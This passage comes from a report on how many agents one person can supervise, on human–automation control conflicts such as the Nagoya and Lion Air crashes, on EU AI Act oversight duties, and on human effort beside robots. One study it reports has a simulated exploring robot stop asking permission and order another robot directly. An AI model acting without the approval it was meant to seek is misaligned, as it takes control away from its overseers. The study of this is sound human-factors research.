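Going from four aircraft to eight adds about 12 seconds to the wait, while going from eight to 12 adds 39. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have been on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

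Real pilots would probably do worse than the model predicts, because it covers only radio calls and assumes that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly. In the original experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the NASA-TLX scale, even though the model predicts that they would be free for a fifth of the session. They also often used the wrong call sign or frequency, although these errors were common with four aircraft too.

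Average utilisation is also a poor guide to how bad the busiest moments are. Saephan and Sadler give examples with the same number of aircraft in which the sessions with the lowest utilisation had some of the longest queues, because calls came in clusters separated by quiet periods. Similarly, a developer who starts four agents together on similar jobs may get all their questions at once. Staggering the starts could shorten the queue without reducing the number of agents.

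### Is there a safe limit?

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. Saephan and Sadler trace that limit to work from 1978 and 1980, and cite a 2007 study in which performance also suffered below 40 per cent. Within these limits, one pilot could handle between six and ten air taxis. But Saephan and Sadler warn that the limits may not apply to this new kind of fleet, that the best range may differ from job to job, and that long stretches without a break may cause errors whatever the average utilisation.

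In the queueing formula, the average wait rises smoothly with utilisation, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. A request waits 2.3 times as long as an answer takes when utilisation is 70 per cent, 4 times as long at 80, and 9 times as long at 90. The right limit depends on how much harm a wait does. A paused coding agent wastes some time, but a drone heading for closed airspace may need an answer within seconds. A designer can reasonably start planning with 70 per cent, as long as she then tests whether people can cope when something fails.

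The limit also has to cover everything the person does. Suppose the developer wants to be busy for at most 42 minutes of each hour (70 per cent). She spends 15 of those minutes checking running agents and dealing with colleagues, which leaves 27 for requests. Each agent's requests take 10 minutes an hour, so she has time for two agents, although the fan-out formula gave six.

Even so, a count of busy minutes treats all interruptions alike. A NASA working group has suggested that a pilot's workload depends on how many problems need human intervention, not on the number of aircraft as such. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, offers some evidence on what makes those problems demanding. Pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones, and temporary no-fly zones blocked the routes of two or four of them at a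 time. The researchers trained a model on records of what the pilots did to predict whether ratings on four NASA-TLX scales would be high or low. It was right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four ratings, while the number of drones affected helped predict only the effort rating. Chandarana and colleagues take this as a sign that reorienting to a drone adds to workload. They may be right, but the measure also includes the time spent working out a new route, so a difficult route would produce the same pattern. They had usable data from only ten pilots, who had to speak their commands to a researcher because of pandemic restrictions.

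### Different kinds of agent

Supervising different kinds of agent may be harder than supervising several of the same kind, because the person has to remember how each kind works. Xu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 12 students at Tsinghua University in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (2023). One type of agent recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a job, and the student had to check the recommendation against newer information that the agent did not have. The other type kept a ship on course while the student watched four readings and decided whether to take over.

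The students worked with one agent at a time or two at once, and with one type of agent or both, but always did the same total number of tasks. Working with two at once raised their average NASA-TLX score from 39.8 to 48.3, and mixing the types raised it from 42.7 to 45.4. Working with two at once also lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness from 25.0 to 16.6. Mixing the types lowered these ratings further only when students worked with two agents at once.

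The same amount of work became harder when the students had to divide their attention. Fan-out doesn't measure this added difficulty because it only adds up minutes. A designer should consider letting two agents take turns if this wouldn't cause a harmful delay.

A second experiment, with 22 students, tested the effect of *transparency*, or how much of an agent's reasoning a person can see. In the less transparent version, the vehicle agent gave only its recommendations and the ship agent marked abnormal readings. In the more transparent version, the vehicle agent also showed how it had calculated the scores, and the ship agent added an analysis to help diagnosis. The more transparent version lowered the average NASA-TLX score from about 42 to 36, raised awareness ratings and increased accuracy from about 75 to 82 per cent.

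Xu and colleagues recommend transparency as an easy way to help people supervise several agents. The second version was more transparent, but it also did some of the students' calculation and diagnosis for them, so part of the benefit may have come from the higher degree of automation. Both tasks had clear rules, and the extra information was exactly what the students needed to apply them. A long explanation from a coding agent might take more time to read than it saves. Neither experiment used more than two agents, and in the second experiment the type of agent no longer made a clear difference to load.

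### Developers with several coding agents

Most people who use coding agents still run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that 67.4 per cent of users in organisations and 63.9 per cent of individual users never had two agents working at once during the study period. Most of the others never had more than two. In another group of users, 28.6 per cent had five or more agents working at once at some point. The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues had, at their busiest, run between three and eight sessions themselves, and one had also given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

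Long and colleagues then tested whether better support would let people supervise more agents. Their tool, ParallelPilot, plans which jobs can run at the same time, records each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents have finished, stopped or asked a question. In August 2026, 16 developers each completed two 20-minute blocks of programming, one with the tool and one without it. Each block had six small jobs and used GitHub Copilot as the agent.

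With the tool, developers completed 63 per cent more jobs per minute. They finished an average of 5.69 of the six jobs, compared with 4.19 without it, and ran 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31. On seven-point scales, they rated how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 with the tool and 3.63 without it, and the mental effort of keeping track at 2.75 and 4.63. If the tool mainly helped them notice waiting agents sooner, it shortened the kind of delay that was largest in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

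The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, rating their control 4.31 on average compared with 3.94 without it. They were also no more confident about correcting an agent, and nine of the 16 found the agent's output equally easy to verify with or without the tool. Some said they knew less about the work than before, and one described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Checking each window by hand had been tiring, but it had also reminded them what the agents were doing.

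These results provide little evidence about how many agents a developer can supervise over a working day. Participants didn't have to review code or merge changes, which would add considerably to interaction time. They also had little to forget in 20 minutes. Most were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and the researchers had recruited them within their own company. Long and colleagues tested the whole tool at once, so the gain could have come from the planning as much as from the screen. Some developers who used the tool first then planned the same way in the block without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

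Dependencies between jobs can also limit the number of useful agents. In Long and colleagues' worked example, a developer with five jobs and three agents asks the planning assistant whether a fourth agent would finish the jobs sooner. It would not, whatever her fan-out, because two of the jobs have to wait for others, and she would have one more window to watch.

### How many agents people supervise in practice

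A conventional airliner has two pilots for one aircraft, while driverless taxi fleets have many vehicles for each remote assistant. In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* and Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, or fewer if part of the fleet is off the road.

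The assistants respond when a car requests information, for example about a blocked lane, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them all. Some of the 70 belong to a separate team that handles collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo did not disclose how often its cars request help, and that frequency matters more than the ratio of cars to assistants. If an assistant is to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, each of 43 cars can take up about one minute of her time per hour. She could comfortably handle that many cars if requests were rare, but not if each car took up five minutes an hour.

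A large team also has an advantage over 70 people who each look after their own cars, because whoever is free can help the next car. In the simple queue from the developer's example, requests would wait 8 minutes on average if two people supervised four agents each, but 3.2 minutes if they shared all eight, with the same amount of work. Sharing works best when someone new to a request can understand it quickly, as is probably the case with a blocked lane. A developer who takes over a colleague's agent halfway through a complicated change may take so long to catch up that the advantage disappears.

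Delivery drones also have fewer pilots than aircraft. By November 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration had certified five US operators to deliver packages this way, out of the pilots' sight and in limited areas. Saephan and Sadler, who report this, don't give the number of drones per pilot. Neither they nor Futurism mentions a legal limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise.

A fixed maximum number of vehicles per person would be easy to check, but it would apply equally to a fleet that requests help once a day and one that requests it every ten minutes. A limit on how long a request may wait would protect passengers more directly, and an operator would have to add staff to meet it if its vehicles began to need more help. A regulator would also need to find out how long vehicles go without anyone noticing that they need help, because a car that doesn't detect its own problem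 won't send a request.

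## Deciding who has control when person and agent disagree

Estimates of how many agents one person can supervise assume that an agent gives up control once the person turns to it. Some agents don't, which can cause a control conflict. For example, a driver may steer left to avoid a hole in the road while the lane-keeping system pulls the wheel back to the right because the car is leaving its lane.

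A person and an agent can conflict over control only if both can move the same thing. They may have different goals, as when a pilot wants to land and the autopilot is set to climb. They may also have the same goal but different information. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system both work to keep the car safe, but only the driver has seen a hole in the road.

A conflict is much easier to settle when the person can tell who is acting. A driver who recognises that the lane-keeping system is moving the wheel can steer harder against it or switch it off. If he only feels a stiff wheel, he also has to consider a flat tyre or a steering fault while driving.

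Opposing efforts can also cancel out, which hides the conflict. Suppose a person pushes a lever down with a force of 6. An automatic controller pushes it up, starting at 0 and adding 1 every second while the lever is below its target. After 5 seconds the net force is still 1 downwards, so the person seems to be in control. After 7 seconds it is 1 upwards, although she is pushing just as hard. If she pushes harder, the controller matches her force a few seconds later, and if she lets go, its full accumulated force suddenly acts on the lever unopposed.

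Two coding agents that edit the same file are also in a control conflict, but editing can stop while someone resolves the conflict, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand and the captain guiding him. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

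The tail of an A300 has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser. The pilots move the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, by pushing or pulling the control wheel. The stabiliser turns slowly to trim the aircraft, which means holding its attitude so that the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
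| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggers the go-around lever. Thrust rises, and the flight guidance changes to go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. |
| 5–7 | The captain notices and tells him to disengage it, but the mode stays on. |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which also go into go-around mode. The first officer is pushing the wheel forward to get back down to the normal approach path. |
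| 13–31 | The autopilot turns the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. |
| 25 and 40 | The captain points out that go-around mode is still on. |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabiliser stays where it is. |
| 46 | He reports that he still can't push the nose down. |
| 52 | A protection against stalling raises the thrust, which pitches the nose up further. |
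| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward. |
| 66 | He gives up the landing and adds thrust. The aircraft climbs steeply, then stalls. |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. |

For half a minute, the first officer and the autopilot moved two parts of the tail in opposite directions. The autopilot turned the stabiliser 7 degrees nose-up while he moved the elevators about 5 degrees further nose-down. At first the elevators cancelled the effect of the stabiliser, and the aircraft even began to descend. But a degree of stabiliser has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator, so the nose-up force eventually exceeded what he could counter with the elevators.

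In most modes, pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force would have disconnected the autopilot. In landing and go-around modes, the autopilot stayed connected. A pilot could override its control of the elevators, but it kept control of the stabiliser however hard he pushed. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that the manufacturer intended this partial override to protect pilots from an autopilot that behaved abnormally. The manual warned of the danger, but the Commission found the descriptions hard for pilots to understand.

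The crew therefore had several things to work out in under a minute, close to the ground:

- *Whether an autopilot was on.* Nobody announced it, and the Commission could not establish which pilot had engaged it. Three times the recorder picked up what was probably the first officer's trim switch, which does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.
- *Why go-around mode stayed on.* Pressing the button for landing mode did not cancel it. The crew had to select other modes first, and probably didn't know that.
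- *Why the wheel was so heavy.* The captain could not feel the force until he took over, and the Commission thinks he was still unaware of the stabiliser's position then.
- *What disconnecting the autopilot would do.* It ended the autopilot's action but left the result in place.

The pilots could not see the stabiliser indicators while looking ahead at the runway, and the indicators were hard to read in the dark. The sound that normally accompanies trimming was off because an autopilot was engaged. The captain may also have believed he could override the autopilot by pushing, since he had experience with the Boeing 747, and another function on the A300 did let pilots help the autopilot this way.

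Crews had run into the same problem in 1985 and 1989. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if the pilot pushed hard enough. Airbus classed it as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the aircraft's computers next needed maintenance.

About half of the 12 causes that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists involve the design of the aircraft, its manual or the missing modification, although the FAA describes the investigation as focused mainly on crew error. The Commission also argued that stress restricts people's thinking and that routine training has only a limited effect on this. It asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design with this limit in mind, which is a more demanding standard than giving the crew a way to take control if they understand what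 is happening.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reported on the accident in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Investigators criticised it for relying on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On this aircraft the sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high.

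The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the runway, warning of a stall. His instruments and the first officer's showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain stopped it with a switch under his thumb, but it started again a few seconds after he released the switch because the sensor reading had not changed. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft went into a dive from which the crew could not recover.

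The Nagoya crew could override only part of the autopilot's action, while the Lion Air captain could override all of MCAS's, but only for a few seconds at a time. To end the conflict, he had to recognise a stabiliser problem and cut the power to its electric motor with two other switches. A different crew had done this in the same aircraft the day before, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

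The accident crew had never heard of MCAS, because the manuals and training left it out. They also had to deal with a shaking control column, conflicting instrument readings, a search for the right checklist and calls from air traffic control. The stabiliser's movements were one symptom among many, and because they kept stopping, they didn't look like a runaway motor. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the report's conclusion that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances.

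Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a malfunction within about three seconds. Its test pilots had practised overriding MCAS in a simulator in 2016, but Aerospace America reports that those tests left out the shaking column and the other alerts. They also never had MCAS activate repeatedly. The tests showed that pilots could override MCAS when they had nothing else to work out. The Lion Air flight lasted about 11 minutes, far longer than the struggle at Nagoya, so lack of time is only part of the explanation, and the crew also used up their attention treating the symptoms.

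After the accident, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once for a faulty reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes spare the pilot from making the same correction again and again. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, also called for tools to help pilots see which of several failure indications matters most.

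### Why people persist

In an experiment published in 2012, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 13 people control a ground robot that searched for and identified targets. While they were absorbed in identifying a target, the battery ran low and the robot automatically headed back to base. Most participants did not work out why, even though the display showed the battery's state. They kept looking at the target and trying to bring the robot back to it, and their heart rates rose.

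In a related experiment with 23 people, the researchers briefly replaced the picture that participants were concentrating on with an explanation of the robot's behaviour. People who got this help were better at letting the robot return. Participants could have ignored an extra alarm elsewhere on the screen, because the picture would still have held their attention. Removing part of the display would be risky in a cockpit, where the pilot may need the missing information.

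The robot was right to turn back, but MCAS was wrong to push the nose down, so a rule that always favours one side will give the wrong result in some conflicts. Such a rule can still be the best choice if the designer knows which side is more likely to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Ways to settle control

Designers have several ways to prevent a conflict or limit the harm it does. Each one relieves the person of some work but adds other work.

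| Remedy | Load it removes | Load it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person has priority | She can act without first working out what the agent is doing | She has to notice that the agent has stopped helping, and catch her own mistakes |
| Agent has priority | She doesn't have to react within seconds | She has to predict and work around something she can't stop |
| Explicit handover | She knows who is in control | She has to take in the situation quickly, often when she is busiest |
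| Blended control | She makes fewer corrections and needs no handover | She has to push against the agent when they disagree, and judge how much of the result is her own doing |
| Coactive design | She spends less effort guessing what the agent is doing | She has to read its updates and guide it |

*Fixed priority* is the simplest remedy. After the Nagoya accident, authorities in several countries made the modification to the autopilot mandatory, so that a hard push on the wheel would disconnect it in go-around mode. The pilot can then take control without first diagnosing the problem. But an agent that gives way easily can also do so by accident. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were troubleshooting a landing-gear light when someone probably leaned on the control column and switched off the altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent in time, and the aircraft crashed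 in the Everglades. A control that gives way to a person should therefore signal clearly that it has done so.

Giving the agent priority makes most sense when a person can't react in time and a mistaken intervention would do little harm. Automatic emergency braking, for example, helps a driver who brakes half a second too late, and an unnecessary stop on an empty road is mostly just annoying. Designers should be much more careful with an agent that can act repeatedly, as MCAS did, because a small intervention that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated.

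With *explicit handover*, one side is in control at a time, and both confirm the change. This prevents them from unknowingly opposing each other, but the person taking over needs time. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers of an automated car took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A good handover has to convey the state of the system as well as who is in charge. The Nagoya captain announced that he was taking over, but nobody told him where the stabiliser was, which he needed to know to use the wheel.

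### Sharing the controls

*Blended control* combines the actions of the person and the agent as both act at once. In a car, the system can apply a gentle force to the steering wheel, so the driver feels where the system would steer and can follow or resist. In 2012, Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested this with 42 drivers in a simulator. They compared ordinary steering with shared steering on curves, and also let the system drive alone.

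With shared steering, drivers reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often than when they steered alone, and their largest deviation from the middle of the lane was 11 per cent smaller. The system by itself reduced that deviation by 35 per cent. Sharing control therefore lost much of the gain in accuracy but kept the driver involved, which is a reasonable trade-off if she may have to take over. However, this evidence comes from ordinary curves, where the driver and the system would steer in roughly the same way. When they disagree, a force strong enough to help the driver also gets in her way, and she has to overcome it just when she needs to steer quickly.

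How well sharing control works may also depend on whether the person's load is rising or falling. In *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a computer test of several cockpit-like tasks done at once. An experiment with 23 people confirmed that the harder conditions raised load and that performance fell most on continuous tracking (keeping a moving marker on target). A second experiment, with 69 people, compared human-led authority with authority shared between human and automation.

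People performed better with shared authority when load rose from low to high, and better with human-led authority when it fell from high to low. They also reported less fatigue when they led. Ge and colleagues conclude that the automation helped stabilise performance as demand grew, but that sharing authority created conflict and delayed people's return to the task. Designers could easily overlook this conflict and delay, because they are likely to test an agent during the busy period it is meant to help with. The risk comes after that period, when the person should be taking back her share of the work but the agent is still doing it.

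Changing who has authority as load changes creates more handovers, and a person who misses one will be wrong about who is in control. The results therefore support testing both rising and falling load more than they support letting authority move back and forth automatically.

### Agents that people can follow and redirect

Every remedy so far divides up control. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, argues that this is too narrow because people and agents working together usually depend on each other even after dividing the work. They distinguish an agent's ability to do a task by itself from its freedom to do it without outside control, and note that an agent can have one without the other. MCAS is an extreme example because it was free to push the nose down but, with a faulty sensor, lacked the information to determine when it should.

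They add a third property to these two, support for interdependence, which means that an agent can help others and accept their help. The agent must be able to report its status if a person needs to know it, and its navigation software must accept her guidance if she could help it find its way. Such help needn't be essential. For example, a robot may be able to reach a room without advice, but it will get there sooner if someone can tell it that a corridor is blocked.

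At Nagoya, this approach would have required the autopilot to detect that the pilot was pushing against it, show that it was trimming the other way, and let him change its goal with one simple action. The crew would have had much less to work out. Johnson and colleagues remark that people and machines share responsibility in flight automation, even though the automation is completely unaware of the people.

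But information takes effort to exchange. Johnson and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people, in teams of two to eight, delivered coloured blocks in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of what the players said was updates on progress or block locations, and the share grew as the order became more complex. The players could have completed the task without telling one another where the blocks were, but they evidently found these updates worthwhile. The study involved no agents and the researchers did not measure load, so it shows only how much communication a simple joint task can generate.

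In a search-and-rescue experiment reported in *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) had 30 people each lead a simulated team of two robots. One robot explored by itself, and the other followed the participant's commands. The exploring robot normally asked for permission before using the other robot, but about four minutes into the mission, it stopped asking and gave the other robot an order directly.

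The exploring robot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also took on a more advisory role, and a button let them forbid it to work with the second robot. Nine of these 15 people used the button, and eight of the nine later lifted the ban at least once. The added control didn't restore trust. Average trust scores fell over the mission from 64 to 55 with it and from 66 to 59 with the promise alone, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Task load was slightly higher with the button, which gave people one more decision to make, but that difference was not significant either.

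Everyone in the study experienced the unapproved order, so Kroon can't separate its effect on trust from that of a slow simulation or a difficult mission, which may also have lowered it. The participants' comments are more useful to a designer. One complained that the exploring robot had taken the second robot, which they shared, just as he needed it. Another saw nothing wrong and believed the robots had followed his decisions completely.

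Many participants wanted to know more about what the robots were doing. The robots did report their actions, but in a chronological chat, so one person had to read back through it to find out which rooms they had searched. A map that marked those rooms would have helped him more. Even when an agent reports everything it does, the person may still have to work out the current state.

### Robots as tools and as teammates

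People may also need different information depending on how they think of the agent. In 2026, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues proposed in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* that a conflict takes a different form when the operator sees a robot as an advanced tool than when she sees it as a teammate with its own thoughts and intentions. The operator and robot may disagree about the task itself, such as how to interpret a threat, or about who should do what.

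An operator who sees the robot as a tool will treat a disagreement as a technical question about how the robot reached its answer, and she has to trust its performance to compromise. If she sees the robot as a teammate, she will explain the disagreement by its motives and judgement, and compromise depends on her trust in the relationship.

Matthews and colleagues suggest studying technical disagreements with the Brunswik lens model, a method for estimating how much weight someone gives to each piece of evidence. Suppose an analyst and an agent both rate a possible attack on a company's network by two signs, a suspicious login and an unusual amount of copied data. On this occasion the login scores 8 out of 10 and the copying scores 2. The analyst gives the login a weight of 0.7 and the copying 0.3, while the agent does the opposite:

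- analyst: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2
- agent: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8

If a score above 5 means an attack, the analyst and the agent disagree even though they have the same information, because they weight it differently. Showing the analyst more evidence would only give her more to read. Showing her both sets of weights would let her see why they disagree and decide which weights suit the case.

To study the other kind of disagreement, the researchers use realistic simulations in which people talk with the robot about what a threatening scene means. If the theory is right, a table of weights would do little to help someone who thinks the robot is hiding something or ignoring her. A robot that talks like a colleague could therefore make conflicts harder to resolve, because it encourages people to look for motives when a faulty reading would explain the disagreement. This is an inference from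 a new theory, and designers should test it before they give an agent a personality or take one away. When an agent can cause harm within seconds, neither kind of conversation is likely to be quick enough.

### Is a right to override enough?

Lawmakers have also had to decide what control a person should have. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In a way that is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, the system must enable the person overseeing it to

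- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

When certain systems identify someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

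These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, so Article 14 would not have covered the two accidents, but they are still useful for judging the idea behind it.

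Both crews had a way to override the automation, but they lacked the knowledge to use it well and the spare attention to acquire that knowledge during the flight. Article 14 covers the lack of knowledge, since it requires that overseers understand a system's limits as well as have a way to stop it. It would be hard to argue that someone understands those limits if the manual leaves out a function as powerful as MCAS. The article is much less specific about attention, and sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee or how busy she may be.

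An override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm.

Load mainly increases the first two. In the earlier calculation for coding agents that pause when they need an answer, requests waited an average of 2.6 minutes with four agents and 10.4 minutes with eight. Suppose instead that each agent goes ahead after 5 minutes without an answer, and the person needs a minute to understand a request and stop the action. As a rough estimate, she would usually be in time with four agents and usually too late with eight, even though she has the same right and means to override in both cases.

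The designer can also lengthen the time until harm, for example by making the agent wait for an answer or by making its actions easy to reverse. This is often more reliable than asking the person to be faster. Recruitment software can hold a rejection letter until the next day with little downside. An aircraft 700 feet above the ground can't wait, and when the first officer at Nagoya disconnected the autopilots, the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had moved it. A provider should therefore test an override with someone who is busy with other work, and measure the time until the system is safe again rather than until she presses the button.

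## Keeping human effort up when an agent shares the task

People who are fully able to override an agent may still stop trying to do the job well. Bainbridge's night-shift operators competed with automation by switching it off, but people can also respond to a capable machine by doing less.

Suppose a factory pairs a circuit board inspector with a robot. She may try less hard because the robot is so fast that she has little hope of earning a bonus for beating it. She may look less carefully because the robot has already checked the boards. Or she may lose interest because she used to find the defects and now only confirms what the robot found. Her manager might see the same drop in effort in each case, but the remedies differ. A new bonus scheme could make her less discouraged without making her look harder at boards the robot has passed.

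### Competing with a faster robot

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, had 60 people compete with a robot arm for money. In each of ten two-minute rounds, the person and the robot separately counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin for three, four or five. The person's percentage chance of winning a prize of up to $3.80 was

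*p* = 50 + *h* − *r*,

where *h* is her score and *r* the robot's. The researchers changed the robot's speed from round to round, so that it scored between about 5 and 45, and a screen showed the score it was heading for.

Each additional correct answer raised a person's chance of winning the money by one percentage point, however fast the robot was, so someone who cared only about the money had no reason to slow down against a faster robot. But people scored 1.72 points (8.4 per cent) lower on average when the robot scored 45 than when it scored 5. They also liked the faster robot less, by about 0.6 on a five-point scale, and were less confident in their own ability, by about 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Their lower scores explained very little of that drop in confidence.

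One explanation is that people try to avoid disappointment, and losing is more disappointing when they expected to win. Suppose a person feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. In the researchers' model, she then values a prize of *v* dollars at *p*²*v*, where *p* is her probability of winning. If she has 25 points and the robot has 5, her chance of winning is 70 per cent, and another correct answer makes a $2 prize feel worth 2.8 cents more. If the robot has 45, her chance is 30 per cent and another correct answer adds only 1.2 cents.

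This model also predicts that a bigger prize makes people more discouraged, but Kshirsagar and colleagues found no sign of that. They could not even show that people worked harder for bigger prizes.

In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (2023), the same team, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, gave another 60 people the same task but added the robot's score to theirs, so a faster robot improved their chances of winning. Every ten extra points for the robot had lowered people's scores by 0.43 points in the first experiment, but raised them by 0.23 points under the new rule. That rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant. People also liked the robot more when it did well, and its success did much less harm to their confidence than before.

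Their example for a factory is a bonus that depends on total output, instead of one that penalises workers for being slower than the robot. The evidence for such a change is direct but limited, because the effect on effort was small and the two groups took part in separate experiments. Neither experiment measured cognitive load, but some participants found the competition stressful, and one found it nerve-racking to see from the corner of her eye that the robot's score was rising. A few complained that a voice reading out their chances every five seconds was distracting. A running comparison with a machine may therefore take up people's attention as well as discourage them.

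### Checking after a robot

People often try less hard at a shared task than at the same task alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In human teams, it is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. The last two conditions also apply to an inspector who checks boards after a reliable robot has checked them.

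*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. In the study, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, soldering faults and cracked components. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The robot made the movements of an inspection but did not check the boards.

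For the first three-quarters of the experiment, the red marks showed every defect. In the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time and rated their effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed.

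The difference is only suggestive, because it appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. Students working with the robot had also searched 240 boards without finding a defect that it had missed, while students working alone had found defects throughout. The students with the robot may have been trying just as hard but had less practice at spotting defects, or no longer expected any.

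The robot was still useful. In the last quarter it marked 19 of the 24 defects and students found another 3.3, for a combined total of about 22 if they left its marks in place. Students working alone caught about 19, or 80 per cent. If the students who followed the robot had checked as attentively as those working alone, the total would have been about 23. An organisation could reasonably accept missing about one more defect, but it would be wrong to assume that a person who follows a robot checks as well as one who works independently. As far as the recordings and ratings show, the robot also saved the students neither time nor effort.

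Other experiments have had mixed results. In one described by Cymek and colleagues, people put as many cotton balls into gift bags with a robot partner as alone, but tended to report less effort. In another, people did better on simple tasks when a robot was present, as they did when another person was present. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, found that people performed worse when they worked in sequence with robots than with other people, although the pay was the same. A robot's presence can evidently help someone with her own task, but a robot may put less pressure on her than a colleague who is waiting for her work.

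### Replacing a teammate

People in a team also have to coordinate, so performance can fall without anyone trying less hard. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports an experiment with a Nintendo game in which automated players joined teams that had one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. The automated player was better at the game than most people. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, and an automated player replaced one member of some teams after the sixth. Over the remaining rounds, those teams collected an average of three fewer ingredients than teams that stayed together.

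The people left in these teams became less productive themselves. According to Columbia Business School, they were worse at anticipating their partner's movements and bumped into other players more often. Teams with low or medium skill did worse, but highly skilled teams did not, perhaps because their routines made it easier to take in a new player. The losses were largest in the short term, which suggests that some of the damage came from having to learn how the new partner moved. Any newcomer might cause some disruption, and an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* mentions that the researchers also placed human newcomers in teams.

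Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report less trust within the team and less individual effort. People disliked playing with the automated player even when it earned them a higher bonus, although sharing in the robot arm's success had made it more likeable in the letter-counting task. The robot arm worked beside people without getting in their way, whereas the automated player shared their space and they had to predict its next move. Predicting takes mental work, so the automated player may have added to cognitive load while people's effort fell.

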